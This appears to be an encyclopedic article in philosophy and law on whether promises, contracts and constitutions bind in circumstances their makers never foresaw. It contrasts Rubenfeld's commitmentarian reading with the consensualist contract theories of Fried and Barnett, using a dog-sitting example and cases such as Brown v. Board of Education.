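# Do voluntary commitments bind in circumstances nobody foresaw? Commitmentarian and consensualist views

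## What is the dispute about?

People bind themselves by promises, contracts, vows and treaties, nearly always without knowing what will happen next. A couple marries, two states sign an arms treaty, or a company that builds artificial intelligence publishes a policy on when it will stop training a model. The dispute is about what such commitments require when something happens that nobody foresaw. Commitmentarians hold that a commitment can oblige its maker to do things she neither foresaw nor intended when she made it. Consensualists hold that a voluntary obligation covers only what the parties agreed to, expressly or tacitly.

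In *Reading the Constitution as spoken* (1995), the Yale law professor Jed Rubenfeld introduced the adjective "commitmentarian" for a way of reading the US Constitution that lets courts use a right to strike down laws the framers never meant it to cover. Applying the word to promises and company policies extends its original meaning, but the underlying disagreement is the same. Promises are the simplest case, and most of the debate's vocabulary comes from discussions of them.

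### The terms

Klass (2020), in *Promise, Agreement, Contract*, defines a promise as the expression of an intention to take on a moral obligation by that very expression. "I promise to feed your cat tonight" is one. The speaker is the promisor and the person she speaks to is the promisee. An intention is only a plan: someone who mentions that she will be at home this evening has described her plans and may still change them. Between the two lie agreements without promises. Klass describes two friends who agree to read a book and discuss it. If one of them doubts the other, he can still ask "Do you promise?", and the question makes sense because nobody has promised yet. (Backing out might wrong the friend all the same, for instance because he relied on the plan.)

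*So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025) describes the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's distinction between personal and joint commitments. Someone who decides to go running has a personal commitment, which she can drop by changing her mind. If two people agree to run together, they have a joint commitment, which ordinarily neither can drop alone.

Consent, in its narrow sense, is permission. A householder who hands over a key and says "come in whenever you like" consents to visits that would otherwise be trespass. In this dispute the word usually has a broader sense, in which a party consents to a term by accepting it, aloud or tacitly, as a diner who orders a meal accepts that he will pay for it. Release frees a promisor from a promise. Someone who has promised to feed a friend's cat is released when the friend says "don't worry about the cat, my sister is coming".

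A pro tanto obligation has real weight, but a stronger consideration can outweigh it. For example, the need to drive a child to hospital outweighs a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Salice and Massin attribute to both Gilbert and the early twentieth-century philosopher Adolf Reinach the view that every promise creates a pro tanto obligation, which persists even when something else outweighs it. So saying that someone was right to break a promise is different from saying that she had no obligation to keep it, though people who argue about broken promises often confuse the two.

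### A dog for a week

A neighbour promises to look after a dog for a week while its owner goes trekking and can't be reached by phone. They discuss the morning and evening walks, the food and the key, but not illness, money or the neighbour's own plans.

In variant A, the dog falls ill and needs a 900-dollar operation and a night at a clinic. The question of scope is whether a commitment requires something its makers did not have in mind, in this case whether the neighbour must make sure the dog gets this care.

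In variant B the dog is well. On day three a firm in another city offers the neighbour a job interview, and she can find nobody else to take the dog. She clearly promised two walks and a full bowl every day, including day three, but it is unclear whether she must still provide them. This raises the question of persistence, which is whether a commitment still requires what it plainly required before circumstances changed.

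One can coherently answer yes to either question and no to the other. One neighbour might think that she agreed only to walk and feed the dog, but agreed to do so whatever happened. She would refuse to pay for the operation, but would miss her interview to keep her promise. Another might think that she took on the dog's whole welfare, and so pay for the operation, but also think that a favour between neighbours lapses when someone's career is at stake. An argument that promises cover more than the parties imagined therefore does not by itself show that they survive a change of circumstances.

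Building exceptions into the promise can blur the distinction. Seana Shiffrin, in a definition that Klass quotes, describes promises as commitments "qualified (sometimes explicitly) by apt conditions of performance". If every promise carries an unspoken "unless something important comes up", then variant B becomes a question about what the neighbour promised. A rough way to keep the two apart is to ask whether the promise would have required this act if nothing had changed. It would have required the walk on day three, but not paying for the operation, because if nothing had changed there would have been no operation.

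Each variant also raises more than one question. In variant A, the neighbour might be obliged to call the vet, to spend a night in the waiting room, to put 900 dollars on her credit card until the owner gets back, or to pay the 900 dollars without being repaid. Someone can accept the first three obligations and reject the last. In variant B, "she may go to the interview" could mean that her obligation has ended, or that it still stands but the interview outweighs it. If it still stands, she probably owes the owner something for breaking her promise, such as an apology or the price of a kennel.

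In variant A, a commitmentarian starts from the purpose of the arrangement, which was to keep the dog from harm while its owner was away. Letting the dog die because nobody had mentioned clinics would defeat that purpose, so he thinks the neighbour must get it treated. In variant B, he will tend to hold her to her word. Rubenfeld (1997), in *On Fidelity in Constitutional Law*, ties freedom to holding oneself to a commitment "even if this holding happens to run against" one's desires of the moment. He is writing mainly about nations, but his terms also cover persons.

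A consensualist asks what the neighbour accepted. She accepted walks and food, and perhaps whatever both parties took for granted, such as ringing a vet. She did not accept a bill for 900 dollars, and her silence about it was not consent. In variant B, the consensualist holds that the promise stands unless both parties tacitly understood otherwise, because she agreed to seven days without exceptions and day three is one of the seven. Consensualists and commitmentarians therefore start from the same answer in variant B. They disagree about scope, and each side needs further premises to reach a firm conclusion about persistence.

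Klass's distinction between voluntary and chosen obligations helps to explain the dispute. An obligation is voluntary if a person acquires it by a voluntary act, and chosen if the parties' choices determine at least part of its content. The legal duties that traditionally go with marriage are voluntary but not chosen, because the spouses decide to marry but the law fixes what marriage involves. Contractual duties are both, though Klass notes that some contract terms, such as minimum wages, are mandatory, and that a court may use public policy to interpret ambiguous wording. Consensualists think the parties' choices determine everything a promise demands. Commitmentarians think some of what a promise demands comes with making it, as the duties of marriage come with marrying.

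### Why promises bind at all

Whether a promise binds in unforeseen circumstances may depend on why promises bind at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts the usual explanations into four families. These were mostly developed without unforeseen circumstances in mind, so applying them to the sick dog requires some inference.

On *normative power* theories, the promisor creates her obligation directly, by communicating that she takes it on. The obligation does not depend on a social practice or on anyone's expectations. H. L. A. Hart wrote in 1955 that the promisee gains a temporary authority over the promisor "in relation to some specific matter". For Joseph Raz, the power is worth having because it gives people more control over their lives, which it would do poorly if it bound them to pay bills they had never contemplated. Both ideas favour the consensualist,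 but other normative power theories may not. David Owens starts from the promisee's interest in having a say over what the other person does, and Shiffrin from what people need in order to conduct close relationships on equal terms. A promise that stopped binding when an unforeseen vet's bill arrived might serve those interests badly.

*Expectation* theories hold that breaking a promise is wrong because of what it does to the promisee, who was counting on it. In T. M. Scanlon's version, roughly, if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do X, knowing that B wants the assurance, and all this is in the open between them, then A must do X unless B consents to A not doing it or A has some special justification. Course notes from Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) contrast this principle, which requires the act itself, with Scanlon's weaker principles about expectations, which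 allow A to give a warning instead. The neighbour in variant B therefore does not meet her obligation by leaving a message to say that she is off.

Under variant A, whether the promise covers surgery depends on how one describes X. Surgery is not covered if the neighbour led the owner to expect two walks and a bowl of food, but it is if she led him to expect that the dog would be safe, even though neither of them pictured surgery. This raises an old objection to expectation theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a circle: the promisee's trust is supposed to ground the obligation, yet his best reason for trusting is that the promisor is already obligated. Likewise, if the owner expects a trip to the clinic only because he believes the promise covers it, his expectation cannot be what makes the promise cover it.

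A *conventionalist* holds that nobody could promise without a shared practice of promising, just as nobody could hit a home run without the rules of baseball. John Rawls states the central rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which is that whoever says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing conditions obtain. Where the practice is just, someone who breaks the rule takes a free ride on everyone who keeps it. A practice can settle questions that the parties never thought about, such as what looking after a dog normally includes, or who pays the vet. That suits the commitmentarian, though a consensualist can reply that people who use familiar words tacitly accept the customs that go with them. The account gives less guidance on persistence than it appears to, because Rawls, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, does not spell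 out the excusing conditions in any detail. Scanlon makes a more basic objection. If breaking a promise is wrong because it damages the practice, the theory is wrong about who the victim is, since the person with a grievance is the owner of the dog.

In Gilbert's *joint commitment* theory, promisor and promisee together commit themselves to a plan under which the promisor does something. Both, including the promisee, must then do what they can to see the plan through. In an example that Salice and Massin take from Gilbert, a man accepts the promise of a telephone call and then takes his phone off the hook, and the caller can rightly rebuke him. The duty to see the plan through could easily extend to the clinic, since the dog cannot be looked after if it dies. But the parties create the commitment only through what they openly express to each other, and neither expressed anything about surgery.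 Variant B is easier because the neighbour cannot call off a joint commitment on her own.

Salice and Massin reject this theory, partly because they think some promises bind without anyone's acceptance. Their example is a woman who tells her flatmate, while he washes the dishes, that she promises to go for a run at five. He says nothing, but at five he can still hold her to it. If they are right, the example is a problem for Gilbert and for any other consensualist who judges every promise by what both parties agreed to. The two flatmates agreed to nothing, so the consensualist must rely on what the promisor alone undertook.

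### Three kinds of silence

The neighbour and the owner said nothing about an operation. We can infer less from their silence than it might seem, because it can have quite different causes.

The dog might be young and healthy and swallow a fish hook on the beach, a possibility neither party had considered. The demand was then *not foreseen*, and there is no agreement to discover that either includes or excludes it. The commitmentarian can appeal to the purpose of the arrangement, and the consensualist can point out that nobody accepted this demand.

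The dog may instead be thirteen years old with a weak heart, and both of them may know it. Neither brings it up, out of tact or haste, or because each assumes that the other would pay. The illness was *foreseen but not provided for*. Their silence is now evidence, but it is hard to say of what. They may have thought the answer too obvious to mention, in which case even a consensualist can find a tacit agreement, or each may have suspected that the other would refuse.

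Or suppose they did discuss vets' bills, could not agree on a limit, and said "let's deal with that if it happens". They *deliberately left the matter open*. It would be strange for the owner to insist afterwards that the promise had covered the 900 dollars all along, or for the neighbour to insist that it had always excluded them. With the fish hook, a commitmentarian can argue that the makers would have provided for it if it had occurred to them. That argument doesn't help here, because they did think of vets' bills. They agreed to discuss it later, but one of them is now up a mountain and can't be reached.

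One party to a commitment may also foresee something that the other does not. Suppose the owner had noticed a lump on the dog's side and kept quiet. Few people would let him hold her to the bill for an operation that only he had foreseen.

The same differences affect whether a commitment persists. A neighbour who had applied for the job the week before she made her promise knew that an interview might follow. If she didn't mention it, she has a weaker excuse than someone whom a recruiter rings unexpectedly. Hobbes applied a similar rule to people who want to back out because they fear that the other side will not perform. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, he says that such a fear voids a covenant only if its cause arose after the covenant was made, because what did not stop a man from promising should not stop him from performing.

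## Why do commitmentarians hold that a commitment can require what nobody foresaw?

Commitmentarians think that someone who makes a commitment ties herself to something outside her own mind, such as a marriage, a child or a principle. What the commitment requires depends on what that thing turns out to involve, which she may have pictured wrongly or not at all. Rubenfeld developed this view for nations before anyone applied it to promises. He set out its core in the 1995 article that introduced the word. In *Freedom and Time* (2001), he gave it a philosophical basis and attacked the modern advice to live in the present, and in *Revolution by Judiciary* (2005), he turned it into a detailed account of American case law. He began by asking why Americans today should obey a constitution that other people wrote and ratified more than two centuries ago.

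### The problem of time

In his 1997 essay, Rubenfeld calls this the problem of time and finds it in several earlier writers. Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no power over it. Rousseau wanted the general will of the present moment to direct the state. Hobbes argued that whoever can bind can also release, so someone bound only to himself is not bound at all. If Hobbes is right, a sovereign people can announce what it wants now but cannot bind itself to act on that if it later wants something else.

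Rubenfeld rejects two quick replies. The first is that the Constitution never binds Americans against their will, because they can amend it. But an amendment needs two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so on any given day the Constitution does override what most people want. The second is that most Americans consent to the Constitution now. Even if they do, that consent can't be what gives it authority, because a majority that sincerely wanted to establish a church or enslave a minority would then have no constitutional reason not to.

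Rubenfeld traces the puzzle to an assumption he thinks nearly everyone shares, that a people governs itself when its laws match its will at some particular moment. In the 1995 article, he calls this the speech model, because its adherents talk about hearing the voice of the people. They disagree about which moment counts. Originalists, who want judges to apply the Constitution as its framers and ratifiers understood it, choose the moment of ratification, but cannot explain why dead voters should outrank living ones. Other theorists want judges to protect the procedures through which today's voters express their will, though many constitutional provisions plainly concern substance rather than procedure. Still others ask judges to speak for the people's evolving ideals, but have trouble explaining why judges would do this well.

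Rubenfeld instead models self-government on writing. A people sets down principles and then tries to live up to them over generations, sometimes against its wishes at the time. Unlike the originalists, he applies this to the founding generation too. If no single moment's will is sovereign, the founders' will on the day they ratified isn't sovereign either. They made the commitment, but their opinions about what it covered don't settle the matter for later generations.

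Rubenfeld uses "writing" partly as a metaphor. He says he does not think written and spoken words need different kinds of interpretation. He cares whether a commitment extends over time, and a spoken promise can do that too.

### What a commitment adds to an intention

Rubenfeld regards holding oneself to an old decision as a form of freedom. In his view, even animals have the liberty to act on their will at each successive moment. Human beings can also give their lives a lasting purpose, but only if they hold themselves to it when they would rather do something else. Bringing up a child or writing a history of Rome takes years, and someone who asked herself every morning whether to carry on would probably do neither.

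That is a good reason to have long-term plans. Rubenfeld denies that a stubborn intention would serve as well as a commitment, and much of his theory depends on this denial. Denning, in *Revolution by Judiciary*, a review that shares its title with Rubenfeld's book, quotes the central claim: "Commitments create—or seem to create—obligation. Mere intentions do not." A woman who intends to swim every morning and one day stays in bed has changed her plans. If she had committed herself to swimming, she would have failed at something, even if nobody else ever knew. For Rubenfeld, committing is a distinct act by which a person imposes obligations on her later self.

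Denning also reports the claim that matters most for unforeseen demands, that people make true commitments without quite knowing what these will entail. The 1997 essay contains an argument for this claim. To commit is to engage oneself to something partly outside oneself, so one has to look at that thing to find out what the commitment requires, not at one's state of mind when one committed. But people know such things only in part when they commit to them, so a commitment can require something that never crossed their minds.

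The argument depends on the commitment having an object outside the person who makes it. That is plausible for a commitment to a child or a principle, but much less so for "I'll meet you at the station at six", where there is little to investigate beyond the words. The argument shows that some commitments can require more than their makers foresaw, but someone who relies on it still has to show that the commitment in question is one of them.

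A consensualist might object that an undertaking means whatever its maker meant by it. Rubenfeld answers this objection in replying to the literary theorist Stanley Fish, who holds that interpreting a text means working out what its author intended, and that anything else is merely playing with the text. Rubenfeld points out that this is itself a claim about what "interpretation" really means, and that Fish does not support it by reporting what any speaker intended by the word. Fish must therefore accept that people can get at least one meaning right without consulting anyone's intentions. If "interpretation" can have such a meaning, so can "the equal protection of the laws".

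The argument shows only that a reading that ignores intentions is possible. Rubenfeld agrees that a reading based on intentions is possible too, and says that the choice between them depends on the kind of text and who is interpreting it. For the Constitution, he chooses by appeal to a theory of democracy. That theory has no obvious bearing on a promise between two friends, so a commitmentarian about promises needs another reason to look beyond what the friends intended.

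### Marriage, children and a kidney

Personal relationships may supply that reason. Rubenfeld asks his reader to imagine being married, perhaps with a child, and wondering what these commitments require. He thinks the question is what family means in this particular life, and that it has some wrong answers and several acceptable ones. It would be a mistake to try to remember what one intended at the wedding, to guess what one would have said if asked, or to ask what raising children must mean to every rational being. Parents who find out that their baby is deaf may never have thought about deafness, but few people would say that learning to sign goes beyond what they took on.

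Christianity Today's *when commitment leads us to truth* quotes the writer Wendell Berry making a similar point about marriage. He says neither spouse can decide alone where a marriage will go, because that also depends on time, history and the world.

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) explains how a commitment of this kind can generate new demands. She imagines a customer who chats every morning with Harry, the barista who makes her latte. The customer has reason to tip him well and to ask after his pet iguana, but no special reason to give him a kidney. If she were committed to him as her lover, she might have such a reason. According to Chang, in committing to Harry she wills his interests to be reasons for her, and under the right conditions this act of will makes them so. On this account she need never have thought about kidneys, because she took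 on Harry's interests, which change with his health and his luck.

This makes the commitmentarian position less mysterious, but also less distinctive. A consensualist could say that the woman did agree to give weight to Harry's interests, whatever they turned out to be, so her commitment requires nothing beyond what she accepted. The two sides can therefore agree about explicitly open-ended commitments, but they still disagree about commitments whose makers used specific terms or assumed that certain things were excluded.

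Personal commitments are also weaker evidence than they seem about whether a commitment survives a change of circumstances. Chang distinguishes the internal commitments she describes from promises. A promise requires the other person to be aware of it in some way, whereas someone can commit herself to Harry without telling him. A man can also sincerely promise to meet a woman for lunch without being committed to her. Rubenfeld accepts that people are free to repudiate most of their personal commitments. They may also change them gradually, until a man who has never renounced his family lives three thousand miles away and phones them every six months. So marriage and parenthood support the view that a commitment can demand things nobody foresaw, but they are much weaker evidence that its maker may not give it up.

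### The paradigm-case method

If a commitment can require more than its makers foresaw, an interpreter might read her own preferences into it. Rubenfeld guards against this with the paradigm case, a concrete wrong or power that the commitment was centrally about. To interpret a constitutional right, judges begin with what the people who fought for it mainly fought to prohibit. They then look for a principle that fits the text and condemns those cases, and apply that principle to every other case, regardless of what the framers thought about it.

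Rubenfeld illustrates this with an imaginary Alabama statute of 1999 that bars black people from practising law, sitting on juries and owning property. A court that upheld the statute would act unjustly, and he thinks it would also misread the Fourteenth Amendment, whose framers set out to abolish the similar "black codes" that southern states had passed after the Civil War to restrict freed slaves. In his view, a theorist who tells judges simply to pursue justice can condemn the decision as unjust, but cannot explain why it would still be a misreading if someone produced a clever moral defence of it.

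*Grand Visions in an Age of Conflict* (Powell, 2006) sets out the 2005 book's names for the two sorts of historical belief. An Application Understanding is a specific belief, held at the time, about what a right prohibits. A No-Application Understanding is a belief about what it does not prohibit. Judges must preserve the core Application Understandings, but they can discard the others. For example, Americans historically understood the guarantee of free speech to rule out censorship and prosecutions for seditious libel, which is roughly the crime of attacking the government in print. They did not think it ruled out prosecutions for blasphemy, but the Supreme Court has dropped that exception while keeping the prohibitions.

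Grants of power, such as Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states, work the other way round. Congress can still do what the founders centrally meant that grant to allow, but their belief that some activity lay beyond its reach carries little or no weight. Judges may therefore find that a commitment binds the nation to more than its makers supposed, but never to less. Rubenfeld acknowledges that this creates strong pressure to expand both rights and powers.

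In Denning's summary, commitmentarians treat the two kinds of belief differently because No-Application Understandings are intentions and never commitments. For example, a man who gives up alcohol might take it for granted that cider doesn't count. He has committed himself to giving up alcohol but not to drinking cider, so if he later realises that cider is alcoholic, he breaks no commitment by giving that up too. He may well break one if he carries on drinking it.

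The example works because he made the commitment on his own. If his wife had asked him to stop drinking, and he had agreed on condition that he could keep the cider, the exception would be part of the deal. Something similar may happen when legislators vote for an amendment because they believe it will leave a certain practice alone. Denning reports that Rubenfeld still counts such a belief as an intention, however important it was to ratification. This is hard to accept for a contract, where what each side refused to give up is often as much a part of the bargain as what it gave. The asymmetry is more convincing when people renounce a wrong than when they negotiate an exchange.

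### School segregation and mortgage relief

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools violate this guarantee. Yet Denning notes that most scholars agree the amendment's framers did not understand it to require immediate desegregation. If the amendment required only what its framers thought they were agreeing to, *Brown* would be difficult to defend.

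The paradigm-case method makes Brown v. Board of Education fairly easy to defend. Judges start from the black codes and ask what principle would condemn them. One candidate is that a state may not use its laws to mark black people out as an inferior class, and segregated schools did that too. The framers' belief that the schools could stay as they were is a No-Application Understanding, so it does not count against the decision. By the same reasoning, Rubenfeld thinks the Fourteenth Amendment protects women from sex discrimination, even if everyone who framed or ratified it meant to allow such discrimination.

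On his account, as Powell explains, the Court in *Brown* introduced a new understanding of equality rather than recovering a lost original meaning, and this new understanding was legitimate because it remained faithful to the old paradigm cases. *Brown* has since nearly become a paradigm case itself. The Court could in principle undo it, but would need compelling reasons.

*Brown* concerns scope, while *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) concerns persistence. The Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts, and on the usual account the framers were thinking of the debtor-relief laws that states had passed in the 1780s. In 1933, during the Depression, Minnesota passed a law that let courts give borrowers more time to redeem property after foreclosure. The Supreme Court upheld it. If the clause was meant to prevent debtor relief, it plainly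 applied to the Minnesota law, and what had changed was the state of the economy.

Rubenfeld does not make an exception for the Depression. In *Reply to Commentators* (2006), he repeats his book's position that if *Blaisdell*, which lawyers widely admire, really does abandon a foundational Application Understanding, it is wrong and the Court should overrule it. He was correcting another law professor, Michael Stokes Paulsen, who had reviewed the book and thought Rubenfeld accepted the decision.

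*Blaisdell* also counts against the book's historical claim that the Court has almost always respected paradigm cases. According to Powell, the only other possible exception Rubenfeld admits is that presidents have used military force without a declaration of war. Powell doubts that this is an exception, because there is a plausible original understanding on which presidents may sometimes do so. One or two exceptions in two centuries would not seriously weaken the claim.

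The implications of *Blaisdell* for commitments in general are less clear. Rubenfeld is strict about paradigm cases because he thinks judges have no authority to repudiate the nation's commitments or gradually turn them into something else. The nation itself can still amend the Constitution if an emergency makes an old commitment intolerable. This doesn't imply that commitments never lapse. Rubenfeld also thinks that private persons may repudiate their own commitments, so we can't infer from his strictness about judges whether a promise still binds in a depression.

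### Can anyone identify the paradigm cases?

Several reviewers doubted that judges could use the method. Chemerinsky (2002), in *A Grand Theory of Constitutional Law*, a review of *Freedom and Time*, found it too undeveloped to be much help in understanding how courts should decide cases. Denning, writing after the 2005 book came out, thought the theory would be extremely appealing if it worked. But he objected that Rubenfeld gives no criteria for identifying paradigm cases correctly and doesn't explain how to choose between rival principles that fit the same cases, or what part precedent should play. Denning also found little guidance on how to resolve future disputes.

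Powell, who defends the method, replies that judges need much less history for it than for originalism. It is easier to show that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment wanted to outlaw the black codes than to establish everything they meant by the amendment. If judges cannot find a paradigm case for a provision, they can rely on whatever force its words have. Powell compares dishonest judges who would manipulate the method to researchers who falsify their results, which nobody takes as an objection to science.

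This is a reasonable answer for provisions that grew out of a well-documented grievance. It is less satisfying when judges must choose between principles. From the black codes, one judge might conclude that states may never classify people by race, and another that states may not keep black people in a subordinate position. Both principles condemn the black codes and segregated schools, but they give different answers about a state university that prefers black applicants to undo the effects of past discrimination. In a passage that Powell quotes, Rubenfeld concedes that paradigm cases do not dictate unique answers to most constitutional questions, and that five justices can redetermine what the cases mean. Powell responds that such reasonable disagreement exists throughout the law.

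He is probably right about that, but it limits what a commitmentarian can claim. Paradigm cases can show that some readings of a commitment are wrong, but they will often leave several others possible. A sensible person could then reject the claim that the commitment requires some particular unforeseen thing. The difficulty is worse for ordinary promises, many of which are not responses to a past grievance. When a neighbour agrees to look after a dog, for example, there may be no paradigm case beyond walking and feeding it.

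### Do the words settle it?

Paulsen's more basic objection was that judges do not need the method. As Rubenfeld quotes him, he thinks judges should follow the objective linguistic meaning of the text in its historical context, which can differ from how people at the time believed it would apply. On this view, *Brown* follows from the words. The amendment requires equality, segregation is unequal, and those who thought otherwise in the 1860s were mistaken about what their own language implied. Robert Bork, a well-known originalist judge, had defended *Brown* in much the same way.

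This is a serious rival to the commitmentarian view, because it also allows a text to require what its makers never expected. It might also appeal to consensualists, who could say that the makers agreed to the words and must accept what follows from them.

Rubenfeld answers with the example of a recipe that says "flour" where its writers meant "sugar". A cook who uses flour has followed the words, but in an important sense he has made a new recipe. So someone who follows linguistic meaning against a widely shared understanding cannot claim to be the faithful one for that reason alone. Rubenfeld allows that there may still be good reasons to interpret a constitution this way.

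He also argues that the words alone permit far too much. If judges can set aside what people in the 1860s believed about segregation, they can also set aside what people in the 1780s believed about the death penalty, and hold that it was "cruel and unusual" all along. A Marxist judge could announce that private property is inconsistent with equality, though the framers did not realise it. Another judge could find that a ban on abortion imposes "involuntary servitude", which the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits. To resist these conclusions, an originalist has to appeal to the concrete historical beliefs that Paulsen would have him disregard.

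This criticism of originalism is effective because originalists have recommended their theory largely for giving definite answers. But Rubenfeld's own method leaves some of the same questions open. The belief that the Constitution did not prohibit the death penalty is a No-Application Understanding, so a judge who used paradigm cases could disregard it if she found a principle that condemned both the death penalty and the punishments the framers most wanted to abolish.

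The paradigm cases set a minimum that no later theory can remove. Rubenfeld imagines a judge who has read *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence, class and race, and decides that equal protection now calls for a paternalistic attitude towards some racial groups. The word "equal" alone doesn't rule out her interpretation, but the black codes are a paradigm case of what equal protection forbids, and any interpretation that would permit the black codes again is wrong from the start.

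### People who never committed themselves

Rubenfeld's theory also faces the objection that no living American voted for the Fourteenth Amendment, so even if commitments can bind people to unforeseen things, it is unclear why this one should bind anybody now. His answer requires a people to exist over time as a single subject, much as a person does. In 1997 he said he would have to persuade readers of this, but he did not try to do so in that work. In his 2005 book he assumes "without ever proving", in a phrase Powell quotes, that what holds for individual commitments also holds for constitutional ones.

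Powell finds the analogy unpersuasive, but he thinks constitutional law can do without it. Judges and other officials have voluntarily accepted public duties, and a judge who swears an oath to the Constitution has a moral and political duty to abide by it. He does not think constitutional law has to solve the old philosophical problem of why ordinary citizens should obey the law. His argument from oaths still gives the commitmentarian some support, because a judge who takes the oath cannot know which cases will come before her. Her oath will therefore require decisions she did not foresee, whether or not a nation can make commitments of its own.

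The legal philosopher Felipe Jiménez offers an account that also covers citizens. Many people believe they have a reason to do something simply because it is the law, while many philosophers doubt that there is any general duty to obey the law. Jiménez (2025), in *Legality and Commitment*, assumes that there is no such duty and asks whether the ordinary belief could still be true. He argues that laws would not give people a reason to obey merely by being public, stable and predictable. If they did, a statute that told every adult to touch their nose three times each morning would give them a reason to do so, even if nobody ever enforced it.

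A citizen can commit herself to the law. Jiménez, drawing partly on *Freedom and Time*, defines a commitment as a person's own determination meant to govern her future behaviour. Someone with a general commitment to law treats its rules as reasons "as they arise", including rules that nobody had drafted when she committed herself. Other considerations can still outweigh these rules, but she can't exempt the laws she dislikes and keep the same commitment, just as a vegetarian can't make an exception for certain meats and remain a vegetarian.

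Jiménez argues that commitments have force because autonomy is valuable. People shape their lives partly by taking up projects and attachments that give them new reasons. His example is Giovanni, whose father and grandfather were devoted followers of the football club Napoli. This family history may give Giovanni a reason to commit himself to the club. If he does, he will have a reason to go to the stadium, which the family history alone does not give him. Similarly, Jiménez thinks that a legal system gives citizens a reason to commit themselves to it by respecting the rule of law, even when some of its laws are unjust. The commitment must at least be morally permissible. A gangster's commitment to the mafia may give him no reason to do anything, and a commitment to a sufficiently oppressive legal system would also be impermissible.

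This is clearly a commitment that extends to unforeseen demands, and it does not require a nation to be a single subject. But it does not support Rubenfeld's claim that earlier generations can bind later ones. Jiménez considers the philosopher Laura Valentini's proposal that respect for people who are committed to the rule of law can oblige everyone else to obey the law. He objects that most citizens have never heard of most laws, so their commitment can hardly oblige others to follow those laws. In his view, a commitment gives reasons to the person who makes it. An American who has never committed herself to the Constitution therefore has no reason of this sort to follow it, whatever her ancestors did.

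A person who makes a commitment alone can also withdraw it. Jiménez thinks that this may be difficult, especially when the commitment is central to how she sees herself. Withdrawing may also be wrong, but never simply because it undoes the commitment, and merely failing to live up to the commitment does not wrong anyone else. Much of Hobbes's objection therefore still holds. A person who has obligations only to herself can hold herself to demands that she never foresaw, but she can also release herself from them. Someone who has made a promise ordinarily cannot, because only the promisee can release her.

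## Why do consensualists hold that a commitment reaches only what was agreed?

A promisor ordinarily cannot release herself, so how much she has taken on matters a great deal to her. Consensualists think she has taken on only what she agreed to. The word "consensualist" covers a family of views with no founder. Two of the most fully developed come from American contract law, where Charles Fried published *Contract as Promise* in 1981 and Randy Barnett published a rival theory in 1986. Both wrote years before Rubenfeld's article on reading the Constitution, so neither was answering him.

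### Fried's promises and Barnett's consent

Fried bases the force of a contract on autonomy. *Contract as Promise at 30*, a contribution to a later symposium on his book, quotes him as saying that the parties "are bound to their contract because they have chosen to be". On this view, their rights and duties should depend as far as possible on their own will and not on outside standards of justice.

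It follows that a contract doesn't settle questions the parties left open, and Fried accepts this. Suppose a removal firm finds a wasps' nest inside a wardrobe, and the contract doesn't cover the cost of getting rid of it. Fried would call this a contractual accident. The promise principle doesn't determine who pays, so a court has to use other principles. Craswell (1989), in *Contract Law, Default Rules, and the Philosophy of Promising*, identifies two that Fried relies on. One is fault, under which people are responsible for losses they carelessly cause. The other is what Fried calls altruism, under which members of a community should share a loss. Fried therefore thinks people can owe each other something for matters their agreement doesn't cover, but not because they promised it.

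In *A Consent Theory of Contract* (1986), Barnett treats contract law as part of a larger system of rights, in which people own things and transfer some of their rights to others by consent. His test for which commitments courts should enforce is whether someone has shown an intention to be legally bound. *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent* (Barnett 2011) distinguishes promising, which is committing oneself to do something, from consenting to a contract, which is accepting legal responsibility for failing to do it.

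Barnett bases obligation on the consent that a person communicates. If obligations came from the promisor's inner will, as he takes Fried's theory to imply, then someone who said yes and privately meant no would owe nothing. A dishonest trader could then keep evidence of his private reservations and produce it whenever a deal went badly for him. Barnett therefore holds people to the ordinary meaning of their words, unless both parties understood those words in some unusual way.

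Barnett leaves promise-keeping as such to private morality, so his theory does not directly cover a neighbour who agrees to mind a dog. But some of his reasons still apply to her.

### Will, notice and interpretation

The case for limiting a commitment to what was agreed rests on three arguments. Theories like Fried's suggest an argument from the will. Its premises are that a voluntary obligation binds a person because she chose it, and that nobody chooses a demand she has neither expressed nor taken for granted. The conclusion is that such a demand is not part of her voluntary obligation.

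A contrast in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the consensualist view more plausible. A man who deliberately damages someone's property incurs an obligation through his own act, but not by willing it. If the window he breaks turns out to be antique, he may owe more than he expected. A promise, by contrast, seems to create its obligation directly by an act of will, so it would be odd if the obligation included things the promisor never willed.

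The weakest part of the argument from the will is its premise about what people choose. Someone who chooses to buy a house gets its cracked drain too. A commitmentarian can reply that a promisor likewise chooses a marriage or a dog's welfare, along with whatever that turns out to involve. The argument succeeds against this reply only where the promisor committed herself to particular acts.

People can also agree to only so much without knowing what it will involve. Bagchi (2024) observes in *Consent and Disagreement* that people rarely take blank-cheque consent to be meaningful. A patient who tells his doctor to treat him however she thinks best has not agreed to let her replace his heart and lungs with a machine. So even a deliberately open-ended commitment may exclude some of what its words allow.

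Another argument appeals to fair notice. It is fair to hold someone to a demand only if she had a reasonable chance to learn of it before committing herself. She had no such chance if nobody could have foreseen the demand, so it would be unfair to treat it as part of her commitment. Barnett gives notice a central place in contract law. He thinks contract law should mark the boundaries between people's rights clearly enough for everyone to find them.

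Notice does not always favour the promisor, though. A tenant who agrees to do "all repairs" may be thinking of dripping taps, but the wording is fair warning that she may have to repair the roof. The promisee needs notice too, because he makes plans based on what he has been told. And a person can know that a commitment is open-ended without knowing what it will require. An insurer cannot predict which houses will burn down, but it cannot complain of lack of notice when one does. The argument from notice therefore ties a commitment to what its words and circumstances publicly convey, which may be more than the promisor had in mind.

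The remaining argument is that an open-ended commitment gives whoever interprets it power over what the promisor must do later. Where the agreement sets no limit, the interpreter's own opinions will shape the answer. Barnett worries about this in the law. He argues that if courts enforced contracts as moral commitments, they would start to weigh the parties' moral merits. They might then enforce promises that the parties never considered legally binding, and refuse to enforce some that the parties did consider binding.

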